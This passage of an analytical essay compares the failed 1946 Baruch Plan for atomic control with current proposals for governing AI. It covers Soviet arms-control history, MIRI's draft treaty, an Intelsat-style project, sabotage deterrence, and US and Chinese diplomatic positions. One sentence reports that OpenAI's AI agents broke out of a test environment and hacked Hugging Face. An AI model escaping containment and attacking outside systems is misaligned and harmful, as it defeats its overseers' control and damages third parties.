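Leaving out Baruch's veto clause would have removed the Soviet fear of an authorised war that Moscow could not block. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with Acheson and Lippmann that the veto was strategically irrelevant. They add that Baruch had oversold the veto's importance to the American public and left himself little room to back down. Omitting the clause was the smallest concession available and the least likely to be enough, since every other Soviet objection would have remained.

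National ownership with inspection, which Moscow proposed in 1947, would have removed more of the Soviet objections. The Soviet government would have kept control of its reactors and economic plan, and a hostile majority would have had far less to decide. But this system would have needed more inspection than the American plan, because a government that runs its own plants can more easily divert material or seize a stockpile. The trade-off would have become more severe, and Washington would have had the stronger reason to refuse.

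The United States could have combined, in one offer, national plants with permanent inspectors, a right to search for secret plants, an immediate halt to bomb production, disarmament in step with the survey, and no change to the veto. This would have met most of Gromyko's public objections. Stalin accepted constant control of an atomic ban in a cable of November 1946, which gives some reason to think that Moscow would at least have discussed the offer. But Arkady Sobolev, a Soviet official at the UN, told one of Baruch's aides that autumn that his country wanted the freedom to pursue its own policies without outside control, not equality. The offer would still have required the Soviet Union, a closed country, to let foreigners search its territory, and Stalin to stop his project while only the United States had bombs.

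An agreement that let both countries keep a few bombs would have been easier to accept, because inspectors could have missed a bomb or two without disaster and the Soviet Union could have retaliated if the Americans broke their word. The best outcome Goldschmidt could imagine was an agreement of this kind. But in 1946 it would have meant asking the United States to wait for the Soviet Union to catch up, or to help it do so, and probably few senators, if any, would have voted for that.

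### Soviet conduct after 1949

The Soviet Union accepted a good deal of international control once it had its own nuclear weapons. Which controls it accepted depended on what they would let foreigners see.

| Year | Arrangement | Soviet response | Inspection of Soviet territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | American "Open Skies" proposal for flights over each other's country | Refused it as spying | Yes, from the air |
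| 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency | Joined at the start | None required |
| 1959 | Antarctic Treaty | Signed it and accepted inspection of bases in Antarctica | None |
| 1963 | Ban on nuclear tests except underground | Signed it, after offering only two or three inspections a year for a complete ban | None |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Helped to draft it and signed | None required |
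| 1972 | First agreement limiting long-range missiles | Signed it | None; satellites did the checking |
| 1987 | Treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles | Signed it | Missile bases and the gates of a factory |

The Antarctic case is minor, but it shows that Soviet leaders rejected inspectors where there were Soviet secrets to find, rather than on principle. In a 1959 disarmament proposal to the UN, the Soviet government admitted that inspection was necessary but said that what inspectors learned before disarmament was complete might harm national security.

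The Soviet government was sceptical when President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and at first it wanted a ban on atomic weapons before anything else. It later joined the negotiations, partly out of the same concern about American dominance that it had raised in the 1940s. It did not want the United States to dominate the peaceful uses of atomic energy around the world. In the talks it supported India and other developing countries that objected to strict safeguards.

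Soviet membership in the International Atomic Energy Agency is weak evidence that catching up with the United States made the Soviet Union willing to accept a scheme. In 1957 it had hydrogen bombs but, by later estimates, only about 660 nuclear weapons, while the United States had more than 5,500. Joining also required little of it, since the agency owned none of its plants and membership did not oblige it to open any of them to inspection.

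By 1968 the gap mattered less because the Soviet Union, with perhaps a third as many warheads as the United States, had enough missiles to destroy American cities even after an American attack. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of that year required only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection. An article in the magazine Asterisk describes the treaty as the product of a tacit partnership between the two powers, which had begun serious talks in 1965. The Quincy Institute likewise regards their cooperation as the historical foundation of the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

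Soviet support for this treaty shows that Moscow had no fixed objection to international control or to unequal rules. But the rules now favoured the Soviet Union, so its support does not show that a trailing power would accept them. Much else had changed. Stalin had been dead for fifteen years, and satellites could watch missile sites without anyone's permission. Soviet leaders badly wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and the treaty helped with that. China, by then a hostile neighbour, had tested a bomb in 1964.

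China took up the objection that the Soviet Union had dropped. It denounced both the 1963 test ban and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as attempts by the two superpowers to preserve their monopoly, and it joined the latter only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power. India refused to sign a treaty that would have bound it but not China, and has stayed out. These are only two more cases, and each government had its own reasons, but they make it harder to attribute the Soviet objection to Stalin's personality.

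Asterisk's article counts 191 signatories to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly all of which have accepted that others will have the bomb and they will not. It attributes this to military alliances, export controls and inspections, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing belief that nuclear weapons are not worth having. West Germany and Japan were technically capable of building bombs but gave up the option under American protection. Many trailing states have accepted a permanent disadvantage, but usually because the leader protected them or they had no nuclear rival. In 1946 the Soviet Union was the leader's main rival, and no stronger country could have protected it.

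By the time the Soviet Union let American inspectors onto its missile bases, both governments had changed their minds about what was safe. The United States had first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but American officials realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. They proposed a narrower scheme, with a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders had concluded that the military's secrecy was hiding waste and incompetence more than anything the Americans could use in a war.

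## The same objection in proposals to control AI

No government has proposed a Baruch Plan for AI, but writers on AI policy often cite the original. Zaidi and Dafoe studied it for lessons about powerful new technologies and listed ways in which AI differs from atomic energy. Several of these differences affect how much a trailing power would lose by accepting international control.

### Where AI differs from the atom

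Governments paid for and controlled atomic technology in its early decades, but companies do most of the work on AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expected them to continue regardless of what governments did. AI is also a large industry, whereas Gromyko was defending atomic power stations that nobody had yet built. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) values China's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, about $175 billion, and counts over 6,200 AI companies. An international owner or licensing body would make decisions about existing businesses, so the economic part of the Soviet complaint would be stronger today.

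Knowledge of AI is also more widespread. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe called the technology more international and public than atomic energy had been, with lower barriers to entry. This weakens the charge of entrenchment, because no one holds a monopoly that a treaty could preserve. Since then the leading American companies have published less about how they build their best models, but China has strong AI developers of its own, whereas the Soviet Union had no comparable bomb-makers in 1946.

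Verification looks harder for AI than it was for the atom. Other countries can detect an atomic test from abroad, and controlling uranium disrupts little other industry. A data centre that trains a dangerous AI model may look much like one that does ordinary commercial work, and anyone with access to a finished model can copy it onto a few storage drives. Inspectors would have to find out what the computers were doing, and might see trade secrets or military work in the process. The transparency–security trade-off is therefore probably worse as well, since AI's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and both are already common.

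Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious plateau in AI's strategic value, which may be the most important difference from nuclear weapons for a trailing power. Once a country can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating attack of its own, as the Soviet Union could by 1968, extra warheads add little. If AI has no such plateau, a country that is behind can never be sure its AI is good enough, and it has more to fear from a rule that locks in the gap. But this is a guess about a technology that is still changing.

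Other critics reject the comparison more broadly. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history and summarised the objections to doing so. Critics argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is digital, hard to detect and has uses across the whole economy. They add that experts disagree about AI's risks and that nobody knows how fast it will develop. Hatz replies that a historical case can be useful without being a close match, for example by showing which policies are unlikely to work.

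Her defence fits the entrenchment objection quite well. The objection can arise wherever there is a leader, a rival that is behind, and a rule that limits what both may do next. But the 1946 case cannot show how strong the objection would be for AI, because that depends on the size of the lead and the terms of the rule.

Zaidi and Dafoe also noted that Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do, and that future technologies might not give such a warning before governments tried to control them. AI has since produced some warnings, though nothing on that scale. In July 2026 OpenAI, a leading American developer, disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. That September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center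 on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### Three ways to hold AI back

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model and ban research towards superintelligence. Members would check on one another by tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners used them.

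In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, considered a joint project instead of a halt. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most mental work. Their model, Intelsat, built the first global system of communications satellites. It began in 1964 with votes weighted by investment, which gave the United States about 61 per cent of the vote.

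A third proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", needs no organisation. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues put it forward in 2025. As Hatz describes it, if one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals could attack the infrastructure it depended on, and fear of such an attack might deter it from trying.

The questions in the table are those that Soviet delegates asked about the Baruch Plan, applied here to each proposal. The answers about rank are inferences from how each scheme would work.

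| Question | Draft treaty | Project modelled on Intelsat | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses first? | All members must account for their chips | Partners share technology within the project | Nobody; each state relies on its own intelligence |
| Who holds the votes? | A coalition led by the United States and China | Mainly the United States, if votes follow investment | There are no votes |
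| Who punishes? | Coalition members, though punishing either leader would be difficult | The project could penalise its partners but has no hold over outsiders | The rival that feels threatened |
| Would it freeze the ranking? | Partly, depending on where the limit falls | It would probably strengthen the leader and its partners | It would stop anyone from pulling far ahead, if the threat worked |

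The draft treaty would treat China much better than the Baruch Plan treated the Soviet Union. China would help to lead the coalition, while the Soviet Union could count on only two votes out of twelve. The United States and China would also both have to declare their AI chips. But the United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, and a complete Chinese declaration would show Washington how many had reached China despite the restrictions. It would also show how far China still depended on foreign chips, much as an ore survey would have exposed Stalin's shortage of uranium.

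The draft's main answer to worries about rank is that superintelligence could kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. A government that believed this would care less about being second, but one that didn't would mainly see the limits on its own progress. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Punishing violators would be as awkward a problem as it was in 1946. The United States and China together could put heavy pressure on a small country that broke the rules. If one of them broke the rules, the other would face the choice Acheson described between doing little and risking a war.

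Hadshar and MacAskill argue that Intelsat gave the United States and its allies more than the United States could have achieved alone. This is a good answer to an ally that wants a share, but it gives a rival little reason to join. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 founded its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in which each member had one vote. China might respond similarly to an American-led AI project.

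The sabotage proposal is the only one of the three that would give the trailing power a veto. China could stop an American project without seven votes on a council, and the United States could not outvote it. However, each country would need to know where the other's important data centres were and how far its work had progressed, so each would have strong reasons to spy on the other and hide its own work. Hendrycks and colleagues also combine the threat of sabotage with measures to make the United States more competitive, which would do little to reassure Beijing.

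Some proposals answer the charge of entrenchment by promising to share the benefits. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), as summarised by Hatz, proposes that member states regulate their own most advanced AI, spread its benefits widely, and jointly restrict chip supplies to countries that stay out. Like the American plans of 1946, it relies on controlling a scarce input, but the states that already control the supply of chips would impose the restrictions. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who want to revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control, recognise that a club of advanced countries could deepen the division between members and non-members.

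### How large is the lead?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb a little over four years after the first American test. The American lead in AI is much shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. These figures cover only released models, so they would miss a longer lead if an American company were holding back its best model.

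Whether a halt would preserve such a lead depends on what exactly it stopped. Suppose a treaty took effect on 1 January 2027, with China seven months behind:

- If each country had to stop with the models it already had, China would remain seven months behind for as long as the treaty lasted.
- If the treaty set a ceiling at the level of the best American model, Chinese developers could keep working until they reached it, perhaps in August 2027.
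- If the ceiling was lower than that, much would depend on whether the United States had to withdraw the models that were already above it.

The last case resembles the dispute over the American bombs. A treaty that let the leader keep its most capable models until inspectors had finished their work would raise Gromyko's question of when the leader would give them up. Destroying the models would also be harder to verify than dismantling a bomb, because a hidden copy would work as well as the original.

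A ceiling on model quality might bring the United States and China level in that respect but leave the United States with a large advantage in computing power, unless it also limited chips. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they had catalogued, while China had about 15 per cent. A country with five times the computing power can run roughly five times as many copies of the same model.

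When the lead is short, the trailing country gives up less by halting than the Soviet Union would have. But it may also be less willing to stop if it thinks it is about to overtake the leader. The leader may refuse too, because a rule that lets the follower catch up would erase a lead it worked hard to gain.

### What Chinese officials say

Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023, opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, as well as "technological monopolies". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI.

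China founded that organisation a year later. It will be based in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which mentions no inspectors, limits on training or penalties. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the body as an attempt to shape the rules from outside the UN system, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He said the next day that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern the technology.

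The same month, China submitted a position paper to a UN meeting on digital security. The state-run Global Times reported it under the headline *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026).

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, made a more practical version of the complaint to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises his speech. Fu opposed exclusive "small circles" in technology and attempts to make countries take sides, which he said harmed smaller states in particular. He wanted every country to be free to choose its AI products according to its needs and the market. His argument is about fairness, but that freedom would also help Chinese companies find customers abroad.

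Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that two months later Fu told the Council that countries should not stretch the idea of national security too far or put up "technological barriers". He opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty and called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology. Soviet delegates could have given much of this speech, but Fu was presumably objecting in part to American restrictions on chips, whereas the Soviet Union was objecting to a plan for international control.

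The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

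None of these statements includes the argument that a halt to advanced AI would entrench American dominance, though some analysts expect China to make it. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals cannot be expected to see a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They also think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. Their prediction fits China's complaints about monopolies, but it is hard to test while the United States offers no plan for China to accept or refuse.

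### What American officials say

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In another statement to a UN body that year, the United States called attempts to control AI through the UN counterproductive and said that governance "must respect national sovereignty". Vyshinsky had made much the same appeal to sovereignty when he defended Soviet atomic plants.

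American policy also gives a suspicious rival evidence to cite. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a July 2025 executive order on AI exports sought worldwide adoption of American technology and standards to secure continued American technological dominance. In 1947, by contrast, Austin had angrily denied that the United States wanted an atomic monopoly. The export order does not prove that an American plan for controlling AI would serve the same end, but Chinese diplomats could cite the order's stated aim and would not need to infer the ambition from a voting rule.

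Washington's position changed little over the following year. Kratsios repeated the refusal in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that AI could not thrive under "bureaucracies and centralized control" (AFP, *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In June another official, Jacob Helberg, proposed partnerships among free-market economies as the alternative (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). China would probably see such partnerships as the kind of small circles that Fu criticised.

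On 22 September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that proposals for international oversight of AI were a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, and that he would not stifle its growth. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg 2026) contrasts his position with that of the heads of two leading American developers, who were due to brief the Security Council the next day. Earlier that month Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and give independent evaluators complete access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported him. The American government owned atomic technology in 1946 and offered to hand it over, whereas in 2026 some of the owners of AI wanted outside checks but the government did not want an international body to carry them out.

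Kratsios told the Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. Trump again opposed global regulation at the Shenzhen summit in November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### A partial reversal of 1946

The United States, which leads in AI, now makes several of the arguments that the Soviet Union made in 1946, when it was behind in atomic technology. The United States objects to central control and defends national sovereignty. It could also expect to be in the minority in some of the bodies that might govern AI. China's new organisation began with 29 members, not including the United States, and many of the developing countries that have joined the UN since 1946 have close ties with Beijing. American officials give other reasons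 for rejecting central control, chiefly economic growth and dislike of bureaucracy, but an international majority looks less safe to Washington now than it did to Baruch.

China's proposals resemble Gromyko's first draft more than Baruch's plan. They appeal to smaller countries and put the United States in the position of refusing, but they include no inspectorate and would require little of China. Gromyko's draft would at least have required the United States to destroy its bombs, whereas the published aims of the World AI Cooperation Organization would not require China or the United States to stop training a model.

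The United States is refusing control, and China has not really proposed it. The demand for binding rules comes mainly from countries further behind. Roytburg reports that the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures before the General Assembly met, and that neither the United States nor China supported them. Those countries have less to lose from a halt, since few of them have a company close to the lead. They might still object to a treaty that left the United States and China in charge, as China and India objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

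If China proposed a strict limit on AI, Americans who value their country's lead would probably be the ones to suspect hidden motives this time. They would suspect a plan to hold back the United States while Chinese developers caught up. Their suspicion could be as reasonable as Gromyko's, and just as hard to disprove by examining China's intentions.

Washington and Beijing have meanwhile taken a much smaller step, agreeing in September 2026 to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews, prints the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The agreement resembles the direct approach to Moscow that Stimson wanted, but unlike his proposal it does not halt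 any work, so it cannot freeze either side's position.

Even this could run into the old difficulty about secrets. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent plans for the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing AI. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Tests of what an AI model can do may also reveal something about how its developers built it.

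The legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article of 24 November, that the American and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing an AI system. The article's picture caption still listed the governments' dialogue as due that month. An agreed standard for release would bind both countries without giving either a vote over the other, though each would have to trust the other to apply it.

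Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House official had already said the United States would press the other governments there not to create new bodies to oversee AI.
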